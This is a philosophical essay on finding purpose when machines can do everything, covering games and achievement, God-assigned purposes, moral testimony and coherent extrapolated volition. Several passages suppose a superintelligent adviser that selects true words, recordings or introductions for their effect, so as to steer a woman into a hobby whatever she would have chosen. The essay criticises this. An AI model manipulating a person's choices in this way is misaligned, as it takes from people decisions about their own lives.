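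Hurka offers a simple model of what makes an achievement greater. Each goal a person reaches is worth one unit, plus one for every other goal she reached as a means to it. Suppose our climber gets to the summit by acclimatising and by finding a route, and each of those took two smaller steps. The four small steps are worth one unit each. Acclimatising and finding the route are worth three each, because two steps led to each of them. The summit is worth seven, because six other goals led to it. The climb comes to 4 + 6 + 7 = 17 units, whereas seven unconnected successes would come to only 7. Hurka admits that the numbers are artificial, but the model shows why the helicopter passenger standing on the same spot has achieved so little, and the total doesn't depend on whether anybody needed the climb.

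Hurka himself says that it leaves out sheer physical effort. A weightlifter needs strength as well as technique, and Hurka is unsure why we admire brute strength in weightlifting but not the physical effort of a pie-eating contest.

C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher and climber, locates much of the value instead in the player's aesthetic experience of her own agency, such as the grace of her movements through a delicate series of holds. *How Much Are Games Like Art?* (Hurka 2021) describes and criticises his view. In what Nguyen calls striving play, a person takes on a goal temporarily for the experience of pursuing it and stops caring about it when the game ends. Games also let her try out different ways of acting and move freely between them. This idea is attractive for someone whose days have no fixed demands; the teacher, for example, could play chess ruthlessly on Monday and garden patiently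 on Tuesday.

Hurka objects that much of this beauty depends on difficulty, since nobody sees grace in an easy step up an easy rock. Nguyen gives special weight to the harmony a player feels when a challenge takes everything she has. But a novice on an easy climb can feel that harmony as fully as an expert on a hard one, so harmony gives the novice no reason to improve. I find this a convincing objection to treating harmony as the main value, but not to the idea that people benefit from trying out different kinds of agency.

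In his half of the exchange with Hurka, John Tasioulas argues that the primary good in games is play rather than achievement. *Games and the Good Life* defends a pluralist view that includes both play and achievement. The distinction affects how well games would survive automation, because people who play for its own sake need only time and a willing partner, while those who want achievement have to keep the game hard.

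Hurka also notices that many players want pressure, and most feel it only when something outside the game is at stake. He quotes the golfer Lee Trevino, who said pressure is playing for five dollars with only two in your pocket. In a world of abundance five dollars would mean nothing, so a player who wanted pressure would have to risk her reputation or safety.

### Bostrom's answers for people with stricter demands

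Bostrom uses the term "artificial purpose" for purposes, including self-set projects, that people create in order to have some. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander orders Bostrom's suggestions by how strict people are about what counts as cheating. The first, for the least strict, is wireheading, which means producing bliss directly in the brain. Alexander says deep utopia could do this safely and in endless variety, and could add an intense feeling of meaning. But some people would find such feelings contemptible because they had done nothing to earn them.

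People could instead spend their time on refined appreciation. Machines could give someone the sensibility of a great literary critic, or the ability to appreciate art that no present human could follow. Bostrom isn't sure whether a person who lived for a billion years would run out of art. He suggests that if she did, she could adjust what she finds interesting and learn to notice finer differences. He also points out that some pleasures don't run out, and that a cup of tea on a person's two-hundredth birthday may be as good as the one she had a century earlier.

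Anyone who wants excitement and the possibility of failure has to turn to games and sports, including climbing Everest. The rules of the climb would have to forbid more than helicopters, because a machine could also enhance the climber enough to run up the mountain in half an hour. The climb would still fit Suits's definition of a game, but with a longer list of forbidden means.

Some people would want their efforts to matter to somebody else. Bostrom suggests that one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and could have her brain altered to make sure she kept the pledge. The climber would then be saving her from real sadness, and she would be doing good too by giving the climber a purpose. Alexander calls this "a little gimmicky" and suggests that a more natural version would be playing in a competition that one's community cares about, such as the World Cup.

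He is right that the pledge looks contrived. The sadness and the relief are real, but a machine could cure the sadness in a second, so the arrangement has to forbid the cure, which makes it one more game with an unnecessary obstacle. The person who made the pledge also cares about Everest only as a way to give the climber a reason to go there. Football supporters, by contrast, want their team to win for their own reasons, and would want it even if the players already had plenty to do. An old man who hopes his granddaughter will come to his birthday is like the supporters. An aim that comes from another person's wish seems contrived when that person formed the wish in order to supply the aim.

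Bayesian Investor's *Book review* reports that much of *Deep Utopia* describes how social interaction could give people enough purpose. If so, the book's main answer does not depend on arrangements as odd as the pledge. Ordinary wishes between people who care about each other would supply much of that purpose, provided that people went on having such wishes.

Bostrom's last suggestion, which draws on ritual and the dead, is for people who want to make a difference that doesn't depend on anyone's decision to give them a purpose. A robot can't fast on Yom Kippur in a believer's place. An atheist might have had a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, and only they can do that. Her wish passes the test that the pledge failed, because she wanted to be remembered for her own sake, not to give her descendants a purpose. Philosophers disagree about whether anything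 can benefit the dead, but most people who make a promise to a dying relative think they have a reason to keep it. There are few such reasons, however, and no new ones would arise if people stopped dying.

Alexander asks whether people could go further and make a unique and interesting contribution to many living people. He thinks perhaps not, but adds that most people don't do that now either.

### When talent and training are fully predictable

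Alexander doubts that sport would still be available as an answer. His example is weightlifting, where success depends fairly directly on biology and training. The sport is exciting partly because we don't fully understand biology or training, so an unknown lifter may turn out to have a hidden gift, or someone may find a better way to train. He imagines that a DNA test reveals exactly how strong a person could become, that scientists have found the perfect training plan for each body, and that a computer predicts without error what everyone will lift in two years. The few people with the best genes would then compete to follow their plans most exactly, and one would lose because he missed a session to go to his mother's funeral.

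Team games would be harder to predict, because even a perfect model might not be able to forecast gusts of wind. But some players might have bought better bodies, or had parents who chose each other for their genes. Sports officials would then have to decide what counts as an unfair advantage, and success in sport would depend mostly on skill at arguing over the rules.

Suspense depends on what people know in advance. Someone who watches a recording of a match without knowing the score can be as tense as the crowd was, although the result is already fixed. A society that could predict every lift might agree not to publish the predictions. Keeping them secret would take discipline, and betting would make it harder, but games already have rules that forbid easier means, and this would be another.

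Even if the teacher knew for certain from a forecast that two years of training would let her swim the distance in under seven minutes, she would still have to do the training. On Hurka's account, this certainty takes nothing away from her achievement, because he requires that people reach their goals with a justified belief that they will succeed, and not by luck. She would, however, lose the work of finding out how to train, which is part of the difficulty he values. Alexander's objection is therefore strongest against contests between elite athletes, where uncertainty is a large part of the appeal, and much weaker against swimming to beat one's own previous time.

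He raises a similar doubt about ritual. If everyone became intelligent enough to work out which religion was true, they might find that none was. If one were true, people would know exactly what each act of worship achieved, and going to church would mean no more to them than doing their taxes. Believers who value faith would feel the loss of mystery badly. But people have a reason to do their taxes, so his comparison is a weaker objection to ritual as a source of purpose.

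### Zones without machine rescue

The climber may think Everest doesn't count unless she could die there. If machines will rescue her whenever she falls into a crevasse, she can't get the risk she wants. Alexander reports that Bostrom mentions, almost in passing, zones without these machines. Alexander likes this idea more than anything else in the book and takes it further than Bostrom does. He suggests that people could move to a farming village where they would go hungry if the corn failed, or live in places where nobody understood genetics, so a weightlifter could only train and hope for the best.

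Such a zone resembles the law against computers in the Grasshopper's vision, except that the people in the zone know machines could do the work and have chosen to do without them. The farmer's need for corn inside the village would be as real as any other farmer's, but she would still be there because she wanted such a need.

Alexander then asks what happens if the climber falls into a crevasse and, while dying, shouts that she regrets her choice and wants to be saved. He suggests she would need some commitment mechanism agreed beforehand, perhaps a safe word. He leaves open whether the law should also allow zones with no safe word.

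Suits's definition gives one reason to rescue her. A player accepts the rules because she wants the activity they make possible. Once the climber begs for help, she has stopped accepting them, so she has stopped playing, and letting her die would not preserve her game. The rules of climbing don't require anyone to let her die, either. They forbid her to take a helicopter to the summit, but a helicopter that takes her to hospital only ends the attempt. Climbers today carry radios, and few people think this makes their climbs worthless.

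She might reply that she wanted a climb with no way out, and that this would have been impossible if everybody knew the machines would rescue her anyway. She would be partly right, because a promise not to rescue someone means nothing if it lapses as soon as they want rescuing. But her case differs from Scott's in the Antarctic. Nobody could have reached Scott in time, whereas people have deliberately put her rescuers out of reach, or have ordered machines that can hear her not to help. Both she and whoever runs the zone would have to defend that decision to her children.

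I think a zone is easy to defend only if it has a safe word. It would still be dangerous, since a climber can die before she has time to speak. If she wants more to be at stake, she could agree that calling for help would bar her from the mountain for life. That would be a serious loss to someone who had trained for it for ten years, and it would give her the pressure that Hurka's golfers look for. People who reject this compromise because they want nothing less than death to be at stake are asking others not to help them even if they change their minds.

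Zones that remove knowledge are harder to justify. Alexander wonders whether people who regretted learning the truth about God could have the memory erased and their intelligence lowered so that they couldn't work it out again. He also imagines someone living for a century as Napoleon with little or no memory of having been anyone else. Unlike the climber, who can call for help, a person who has forgotten that there is anywhere else to go can't ask to leave. Somebody outside would have to decide when she should leave, and if a machine made that decision, it would be judging on its own what was good for her.

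Alexander thinks disputes about such zones would themselves give people something to do. Politics would survive in deep utopia because people would still disagree about how much danger to allow. That would be a real question, and they might reasonably refuse to let a machine settle it.

### What a machine could do without choosing the ends

A superintelligence could help a great deal with self-set projects. In *The Grasshopper*, Suits says that the lines in a game are not really arbitrary, because where they fall affects how good the game is. He calls drawing them skilfully the essence of "the gamewright's craft", and a superintelligence would presumably excel at it. It could design a climbing route that was hard for a particular woman but within her ability. It could match the teacher with swimmers of her own speed, check that nobody had bought new muscles, and withhold its prediction of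 the result. It could also guard the edge of a rescue-free zone and listen for the safe word.

Someone climbing Everest would have to decide how much help to allow during the attempt. If a machine told her where to put each foot, she would still reach the top on her own legs, but she would lose much of the planning and judgement that made the climb difficult. Some climbers would accept a weather forecast but refuse advice on the route. A machine could enforce whatever limit she chose, but it couldn't tell her what she would count as climbing Everest unless she already had some idea of what she wanted from the climb.

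None of this hands a value choice to the machine, as long as she has picked the aim and accepted the rules. Suits's definition alone does not guarantee that she has. Hurka points out that a professional golfer who cares only about money is still playing golf, since he accepts the rules in order to play. Similarly, someone who took up climbing only because a machine told her to would be playing a real game, but the machine would have chosen how she spent her time.

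A good designer could also influence the choice without giving any instruction. If the teacher asks the machine for races that she will lose about half the time, it is serving her stated aim. But if she asks it to keep her occupied, it could make each race just exciting enough that she never wonders whether she would rather be singing. She would have a goal every morning, but the machine would have made the decision she had been putting off about how to spend her time.

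## Whether a purpose can be given to someone by a machine

Suppose the chemistry teacher stops putting off the decision and asks the machine what to do with her days. It tells her to learn the cello. Even if the advice is right and meant only for her good, she might feel that the answer would have been worth more if she had come up with it herself.

Whether this feeling is reasonable depends on what the machine meant. It may have been predicting that she would enjoy the cello more than anything else she is likely to try. It may have been judging that learning the cello would be the most worthwhile way to spend her next ten years, even if she would enjoy something else more. Or it may have been instructing her to learn the cello, in which case an instrument and lessons will be arranged for her.

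The forecast is the easiest to accept, since a friend who knew her tastes might have said the same. The machine decides for her what is worth pursuing only when it gives the judgement or the instruction. Philosophers of religion have long argued about whether someone wiser can settle what a person's life is for, because many believers think God does this.

### Purposes assigned by God

On the traditional religious view, people's lives gain meaning when they fulfil a purpose God has given them. Kurt Baier, an atheist philosopher, attacked this view in an inaugural lecture at Canberra University College in 1957. Metz (2000), in *Could God's purpose be the source of life's meaning?*, quotes the central passage. Baier says that we don't disparage a dog by saying it has no purpose, but that a garden party guest who asks a man in livery "What is your purpose?" insults him, because the question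 treats him as a gadget or a slave whose own aims hardly matter. Baier thinks that a God who made people for a task would degrade them in the same way, and he appeals to Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means.

For Baier, the insult to the man in livery is the suggestion that he does not exist for his own sake. Metz points out that this objection does not depend on harm, since assigning the task would degrade a person even if doing it were excellent for her. Baier does not object to people being useful either. We ask strangers what they do for a living, which in effect asks what they contribute, and they don't take offence.

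Metz replies that a purpose can come as a request. God could tell people what He would like them to do with their lives and explain why it has value only if they choose it freely. Metz compares this to a father who tells his adult daughter that he raised her so that there would be another good person on the planet, and that he hopes she will share this aim. Most believers already think that people have to take up their calling freely. Metz is defending a view he rejects, since he doesn't think anyone needs a purpose from God to live a meaningful life.

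A request is respectful only if people can refuse it. Metz (2013), in *How God could assign us a purpose without disrespect*, contrasts a customer who pays for a haircut with one who holds a gun to the barber's head. Both use the barber as a means, but only the gunman uses him merely as a means. For similar reasons, Metz thinks that a God who respected people could not threaten them with eternal damnation for declining the purpose he assigned. The teacher lives on a public income. If the people who run the machine could stop that income when she skipped a lesson, she would be in the position of the barber at gunpoint, however good the machine's advice was.

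Without such a threat, Baier's objection has little force against the machine's judgement. Unlike the man in livery, the teacher asked what she was for, and the machine has no plan of its own that needs a cellist. The objection applies better to an instruction she didn't request, especially one that serves somebody else's plan. If the city wanted an orchestra and the machine assigned residents to instruments, it would be telling her that her purpose was to play in the cello section.

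Metz also considers a couple who have a child because they want a musician in the family. Their reason for having her may be disrespectful even if they never push her towards music or order her to practise. One principle that would explain this is that nobody should create a person for any purpose other than to pursue her own purposes. Metz thinks this is too strict, because her creators could have another aim too, as long as they pursued it only by reasoning with her and making requests. The teacher was fifty when the machine first mentioned the cello, so the problem doesn't arise for her. It would arise for her grandchildren if a machine helped to decide what sort of people they would be.

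### Why the machine's word adds nothing to the cello

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick asked whether people would be satisfied with a trivial role in God's plan. Suppose God created humans as food for important intergalactic travellers passing through. People would then have a purpose, but hardly anyone would find life more meaningful on learning this. *Would our lives be more meaningful if the universe had a purpose* (2024), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, uses a similar case to argue that an assigned purpose doesn't in itself add meaning. *Cosmic Purpose, Creation and Individual Meaning* quotes Nozick's own view that a meaningful life has to connect with things or values beyond itself.

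Suppose a machine recommends the cello to a teacher. Playing it could connect her with Bach and with the other members of a quartet, whether or not a machine had suggested it. The machine can therefore find a purpose for her, but its recommendation can't make a worthless activity worthwhile.

Believers may think that God's case is different because a relationship with God is valuable in itself. Metz argues that if only God could give life meaning, the best explanation would be that God has perfections found nowhere in nature, such as being timeless, unchanging, simple and infinite. (His main objection to the traditional view is that such a being could hardly have purposes.) A superintelligence runs on computers and has none of these perfections. Its knowledge far exceeds the teacher's, which is a reason to consult it but not to think that obeying it would be good in itself.

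Critics of the religious view have argued that if God's plan depends on people, then God needs help and can't be all-powerful. Metz replies that even an all-powerful being can't do what is logically impossible, and no one can make another person freely choose well. The same limit applies to machines. A superintelligence could play the cello better than the teacher ever will, but it couldn't freely choose on her behalf to take it up. So even under deep redundancy, she could contribute something that no machine could supply in her place. She would lose much of this if she also let the machine choose for her.

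The philosopher Sagid Salles raises another difficulty, which Metz discusses in the later paper. If God gave everyone the same purpose, some people would be better placed to achieve it than others, which would be unfair. If God instead fitted each person's purpose to her circumstances, He would restrict her. For example, someone destined to be a human rights lawyer couldn't get as much meaning from being a pianist, although other people could. Metz answers that God could judge people by how far they progressed given their abilities, or could give each person a variety of purposes.

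A machine that only reports that the cello suits the teacher best hasn't restricted her in this way, because it didn't make her someone the cello suits. But if four other pursuits would be almost as good, giving her a single answer could still make her think she has less choice than she does. Listing all five, with the reasons for each, would leave more of the decision to her and take very little extra effort.

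### Being told without seeing why

The machine might give its judgement without any reasons. Alison Hills made the best-known case against accepting moral judgements on trust, without reasons, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), and summarises it in a later survey, *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013). In her example, someone wonders whether eating meat is wrong and simply believes a friend who says that it is. Hills accepts that the friend can pass on a true belief, and even knowledge, but argues that the friend usually can't pass on an understanding of why it is wrong.

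Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a claim is true can follow an explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can work out the conclusion from the reasons and supply the reasons when given the conclusion, including in similar cases that nobody has explained to her. People have to develop these abilities through practice, much as they learn to swim.

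Suppose the teacher believes the machine, and two years later arthritis stiffens her left hand. If the cello was worthwhile because she played it with other people, she could join a choir. If it was worthwhile because it was difficult, she might go back to quantum mechanics. If it was worthwhile for the music, she could learn to listen better. She doesn't know which reason is right, so she has to ask the machine again. She also can't explain to her sister, who asks, why she left the pottery class.

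Hills's second argument is about moral credit. If a shopkeeper gives the right change only because someone told him it was right, he does the right thing, but his action lacks moral worth because he isn't responding to what makes it right. In *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, Altepeter quotes Hills's contrast between a virtuous person, who is her own moral compass, and someone who merely has access to one. Hills's argument matters less for the cello, because nobody needs moral credit for choosing an instrument.

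The philosopher Robert Howell comes closer to the teacher's case in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2012), where he imagines an app that answers moral questions as reliably as a map app gives directions. He thinks people who simply believed it would lack something, even if they knew it was reliable. Distrust can't fully explain this, because the problem remains when the source is oneself. A man with amnesia who learns that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie should believe it again. But if he learns that he used to think abortion was wrong, it would be strange to readopt that view just because he once held it. Likewise, if the teacher found an old diary in which she had called the cello the most worthwhile thing in the world, she would want to know why.

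Howell separates following advice from believing it. He can wear the shirt his wife recommends without embarrassment, but it would be odd for him to assert that plaid looks great on plaid if he can't see that it does. The teacher could likewise take up the cello on advice and wait to find out whether she agrees with it. It would be odder for her to tell her family that nothing is finer than Bach's cello suites when she has heard them once and felt nothing.

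Howell's explanation is that beliefs taken on trust tend to be cut off from the rest of a person's character, including their feelings and motives. He imagines Urkel, who reasons flawlessly about ethics but has no moral intuitions, so he gets his basic premises from the app. Ursula can't explain her actions well, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Urkel understands more, yet Howell finds something admirable in Ursula that Urkel lacks. Similarly, one person might be able to recite every reason to learn the cello but be bored by it, while another plays every evening and can't say why. The second clearly has more of a purpose, so the teacher needs more than explanation.

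The teacher could, however, ask the machine for its reasons. Howell counts a belief as deferential only if it depends on another person's word to sustain it. If she comes to see the reasons for herself, her belief no longer depends on the machine's word, even though the machine prompted it. Hills also has no objection to advice that people assess critically. A superintelligence with unlimited patience might be very good at giving reasons, so if its answer was too short, the teacher could fix that by asking why.

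How much remains depends on which values the reasons start from. Howell sees little to worry about when an adviser supplies only facts, such as whether animals suffer. He is somewhat uneasy about a priest who works out what a person's own values imply, and more so if she doesn't know which values he used. He is most troubled when someone adopts a basic value because the priest told her to. The machine might reason that the teacher already cares about music, company and difficulty, and that the cello combines all three. It would then be working out what her own values imply, as the priest does, and proposals to advise people from their idealised values have much the same aim. If instead it told her to care about something that had never mattered to her, and she couldn't see why she should, her only reason to care would be that the machine said so.

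Even that might be better than nothing. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives people knowledge without understanding, but replies to Hills that this makes relying on it less than ideal, not bad. People don't gain understanding by ignoring a reliable source. If the teacher refused to listen to the machine, she could end up without a cello and still not understand what is worthwhile. Hills herself compares relying on advice to drinking. A temperate person has one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't try to do the same. Similarly, some people would do better to find a good adviser and do what they are told.

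### Whether the risk of error is a reason to defer

In *A defense of moral deference* (2014), David Enoch argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong. He concludes that deferring to an expert who is more likely to be right can be admirable, and that morality sometimes requires it.

Suppose the teacher has to decide whether to tell a friend about something the friend's husband has done, and that on questions like this her own judgement is right 70 per cent of the time and the machine's 95 per cent. If she relies on herself, the risk that she will wrong her friend is 30 per cent instead of 5 per cent. She might become wiser by thinking it through alone, but her friend would bear the added risk.

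The duty doesn't apply to the cello in the same way, because the teacher wrongs nobody by choosing pottery. It could apply if people have duties to themselves, as Kant thought, but even then it isn't obvious that a poor choice of hobby would break one. She does have a prudential reason that resembles Enoch's, since nobody wants to waste ten years. But she would be the one to lose those years, so she is free to accept a higher risk of wasting them in order to make up her own mind.

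Suppose a machine advises her to take up the cello. Ten years of the cello would be worth 100 units to her, ten years of pottery would be worth 90, and having found her own way would be worth another 20. She would get 100 by following the advice and 110 by choosing pottery herself. If pottery were worth only 30, she would do better to follow the advice. The numbers are artificial, but the example illustrates how being told what to do can take something away from a life without making the advice useless. A competent machine would have to allow for this in its answer, and it might sometimes tell her to stop asking and try a few things.

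Few choices affect only the person who makes them. The teacher's neighbours would have to listen to her scales for years, and her family might see less of her. Enoch's argument does apply to these parts of the decision. She might have a duty to find out whether practising at seven in the morning wrongs her neighbours, but none to find out whether the cello is the best thing for her.

Enoch also explains why deference seems fishy even when it is justified, and his explanation applies to the cello. Moral judgements go with emotions about particular things, such as a friend's pain, and not just with a general wish to do whatever is right. Someone who felt only the general wish would strike us as cold. The teacher could love the cello, or she could care only about doing whatever the machine had found worthwhile. If the machine corrected itself and recommended the bassoon, she would be sorry to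 change instruments only if she loved the cello.

### Recognising an expert on what is worthwhile

Even a machine that is right is no use to the teacher unless she has some reason to believe it. She can test its forecasts by counting how many come true. If it correctly predicts what she will think of nineteen out of twenty books and evening classes, she has good grounds for believing its forecast that she would enjoy the cello. She can't test its judgements of worth this way, because she would already have to know which were correct. As Howell puts the dilemma, people can't establish that someone is a moral expert unless they can recognise the right answers, in which case they don't need an expert.

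He then argues that the dilemma is less serious than it looks, because people can check an expert on the questions they can judge and rely on the expert for the rest. The teacher is sure that her work at the school was worthwhile, and that ten years at a slot machine would not have been. If the machine gave a different answer, she would have a reason to distrust it. But the same answer wouldn't show much, because a system that had only learned what people like her say would give it too. Choosing between the cello and pottery is difficult because, unlike in these cases, she isn't sure of the answer.

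Howell also points out that we accept most experts because other people vouch for them. Few people who trust physicists have checked their work, but their trust depends on somebody having checked it by experiment. If the teacher's neighbours told her that the machine was wise about how to live, they would be relying on the same sort of impression that she has. Agreement among several machines would be weaker evidence than it seemed if their developers had trained them on much the same writing.

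His last reply is that we don't normally demand proof of reliability before we believe someone. We ask strangers for directions and set off. If we had to verify every source before using it, we would know almost nothing. This is true, but a person who follows bad directions loses half an hour and soon finds out, while the teacher might lose ten years and might never find out.

Hills thinks a good adviser may not be so hard to find, because people only need someone with the right experience and good judgement about the question at hand, not someone who is right about every moral question. The teacher could talk to a man who had taken up the cello at fifty after years of pottery, and see how his life had turned out. Keynes's experts on how to live were people of this kind, who could be admired for their own lives. A machine may have been trained on the accounts of a million such people, but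 it has no life of its own for her to look at.

She can do better by considering the parts of the machine's judgement separately. It may predict that she will play well enough for a quartet within six years. It may also have found that people who start at her age seldom give up out of boredom. Its accurate past forecasts are a good reason to believe both claims, but they aren't evidence about whether difficulty matters more than company. On that question she should ask for an argument and see whether it convinces her. Experiments can measure how much people trust AI moral advice, but they can't settle whether that trust is deserved.

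### Help that leaves nothing to the person helped

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, raises a worry that would remain even if the teacher had every reason to trust the machine. In his 2009 essay *Free to Optimize*, he imagines an AI that wants someone to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will make $999,750 if left alone, so it gives her $250, and she earns the rest.

On one view she did nearly all of it herself, since she earned 99.975 per cent of the money. On another view she did nothing that mattered to the result. If she had been going to slack off, the AI would have foreseen this and given her the whole million. Yudkowsky compares this with an AI that gives her $1,000,000 outright and leaves her to earn what she can on top. The second AI is far more generous, but it also interferes less, because every dollar she earns is an extra dollar. The difference becomes clearer if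 we extend his example to other levels of earnings:

| What she earns herself | Total if the AI tops her up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives a flat $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

If the AI tops up her earnings to a target, her total stays the same however hard she works, as long as she earns less than the target. If the AI gives her a flat sum instead, her total rises by one dollar for each dollar she earns. So how much of the outcome is hers depends on both what the AI did and what it would have done if she had acted differently.

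Advice can work in the same way. Suppose the machine has decided that the teacher should be playing the cello by the time she is sixty. It predicts that she will otherwise join a choir, so it mentions that she would enjoy the cello. This is true, and she thinks it over and agrees. But if she had been harder to persuade, the machine would have played her a recording when she was feeling low, or introduced her to a charming cellist. It would have got her to play the cello whatever her first inclination. When a machine chooses its words for their effect, a prediction about what she would enjoy can direct her as an instruction would, even if every word is true and the effect is good for her.

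Yudkowsky tentatively proposes that a superintelligence help people by giving them a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to use for their own ends. He takes the idea from law, where courts follow precedent partly so that people can predict what will happen when they sign a contract. Gravity is predictable too, so pilots learn to work with it instead of praying to it. He wants a nicer world that is otherwise free of "meddling gods".

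The teacher could ask for an adviser of this kind. It would answer her questions, give the same answer to anyone in the same circumstances, and not adjust the answer according to what it expected her to do next. But it would also keep quiet while she wasted ten years. She could reduce this risk by asking in advance for a warning whenever she was about to make a bad mistake, another rule she had chosen and could cancel. One reader of the essay doubted that any useful set of rules could be simple, and thought that applying them might itself take intelligence. That is a serious problem for a plan to redesign the world but less serious for one person's adviser, although a machine would still have to interpret what she meant by a bad mistake.

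In *Amputation of Destiny*, posted a few days earlier, Yudkowsky makes a broader complaint about benevolent superior minds. He discusses the Culture, a rich and mostly happy society in Iain M. Banks's novels, held together by superintelligences called Minds. People who want something ask a Mind how to get it. They also need to feel useful, and the Culture justifies its easy life by doing good works among less advanced civilisations, though the Minds could do these better and faster alone. Yudkowsky compares the Culture's people to the children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who fight the White Witch alongside a lion that could have beaten her without them. He thinks giving people "cute little roles" to supply meaning is not enough. In his view, either superintelligences should stay out of the areas in which people make their lives, or the people should have a different emotional makeup.

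He asks readers whether they would want to remain the main characters if they could have the same health and wealth either way. Many would say yes, but the teacher was never a main character in history, and she was none the worse for spending her career in a world with far better chemists. She would object to the machine because it was deciding how her own life went, and *Free to Optimize* explains this objection better than the comparison with Narnia does. A Mind that never gave advice would leave those decisions to her, however brilliant it was. The Culture's citizens decide what they want before they ask a Mind for it, so the teacher would give up more than they do if she asked what to want.

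### When she has come to love the cello

Suppose she is now sixty, plays in a quartet every week, and says the cello is the best thing that ever happened to her. If the machine originally predicted that she would enjoy it, there is nothing to repair, because her enjoyment shows that the prediction was right.

If the machine gave her a judgement, she may have begun by taking its word, but she now hears for herself what is good in the music. On Howell's definition she has stopped deferring, because the machine's word no longer sustains her belief. Hills similarly says that trusting a reliable source can be a first step towards judgements that fit with the rest of a person's character. A simple test would be for the machine to tell her that it had made a mistake and that she should have stuck to pottery. The purpose would still be the machine's if she then gave up the cello, but hers if she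 kept playing.

The instruction is harder to excuse. Some adults are grateful that their parents made them practise, and their gratitude shows that the music has become their own, but it doesn't justify doing the same to a woman of fifty. If the machine gave her no real chance to refuse, it wronged her at the time, even though her love of the cello makes the purpose her own now.

People rarely find their passions alone. A woman may have taken up chemistry because a schoolmaster once set fire to a strip of magnesium, and chemistry would still be her own interest. But the schoolmaster had thirty pupils, didn't know which of them would care, and couldn't have turned her into a chemist if she had been bored. A machine that knew exactly which experience would inspire each child would have far more control over what they became, even if it never gave an order.

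Even if the machine did not shape her preferences, her contentment is weak evidence that the advice was good. People can grow fond of many things over ten years of practice, and she might have become just as devoted to pottery. Her devotion would be stronger evidence if she knew of others who had taken up an instrument on the machine's advice, hated it, and quit without any attempt to win them back. If nobody had ever quit, she would have reason to wonder whether she had been free to.

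## Proposals to let an AI work out what people would want

The chemistry teacher could trust the machine completely and still get no useful answer, because there may be no fact about which life would be best for her, or no procedure that would find it. Several writers on AI have proposed procedures in which the machine starts without any view of what is good and takes its values from people, by working out what they would want on reflection.

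### What Fred would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is to ask for box A, from his volition, which is what he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was. A friend who hands him box A therefore hasn't really helped him.

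In other cases, supplying one missing fact is not enough to work out what a person wants. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. A machine that can inspect Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. It predicts that if he had less hatred in him, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, even though Fred has decided to do it.

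Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should begin by doing this for the whole of humanity. It would look for what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The procedure has roughly five steps:

1. The machine models each person's mind in enough detail to predict how her views would change.
2. It idealises the model. It adds true information that the person lacks, lets her think for longer and more clearly, and gives less weight to desires she wishes she didn't have.
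3. It lets the modelled people influence one another, because nobody forms her values alone in a padded cell.
4. It estimates how far to trust each result. A result has high *spread* if the person might end up wanting any of several things, and it is *muddled* if she would complain whatever she got. Its *distance* is how hard it would be to explain to her as she is now.
5. It compares everyone's results and acts only where they strongly agree.

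Fred would accept the news about the diamond at once, so the distance between his present and extrapolated wishes is short. He might need years of argument before he gave up his plan for Steve. At the longest distances, a person wouldn't understand her own extrapolated wishes, and Yudkowsky thinks those wishes should have much less power to make things happen than to prevent them. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't grasp, that may not be a reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have.

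When judging agreement in the fifth step, the machine might give more weight to a strong and settled wish held by 10 per cent of people than to a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. If the results are too chaotic, it must not guess and should instead consult a programmer or shut down safely. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may turn out to want nothing coherent.

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considered his essay on the idea obsolete almost as soon as he published it. He had confused a procedure for asking what system people want with a description of a pleasant world to live in. He came to think that rules about how much agreement the machine needs belonged mainly to the description, and that people might choose to replace the whole procedure with something else.

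### A question the procedure might hand back

This procedure would probably not tell the teacher what to do with her days. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want the machine to give civilisation emergency help but not to "decide our futures for us". The teacher could instead ask for a personal version, in which the machine extrapolates only her wishes.

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence shouldn't start by working out each person's wishes separately. The programmers would have to fix in advance how individuals may affect one another, and nobody could correct their mistakes later, whereas a collective procedure could hand decisions back to individuals. His objection applies to running the world on individual wishes, but not to a person asking for advice in a world whose rules people have already settled.

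He also gives a warning that does apply to her. He thinks people should invent their own philosophies, because if they rely on their extrapolated wishes, they may one day consult those wishes and be told, "The only answering procedure you know is asking your volition."

The machine predicts the teacher's conclusion by modelling how she would think the question through. If she now takes every such question to the machine, an accurate model of her will do the same, leaving no thinking to predict. The machine could model her as she was before she acquired the habit, or as she would be if she had to manage alone, but it would then be choosing which version of her to follow.

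### Bostrom's case for deferring

In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats coherent extrapolated volition as one example of indirect normativity, which means giving an AI a procedure for finding the right values instead of a list of values. He proposes this approach because "we may not know what we truly want, what is in our interest", or what is right.

A list of values written in 1800 would probably have included some prejudice that almost everybody now rejects, and a machine that followed the list perfectly would have preserved the prejudice. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a later paper that shares Yudkowsky's title, Tarleton (2010) adds that programming in any one moral theory would face philosophical and immediate ethical difficulties. Muehlhauser and Helm, in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, also favour starting from ideal preferences, because people find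 it hard to specify what they want.

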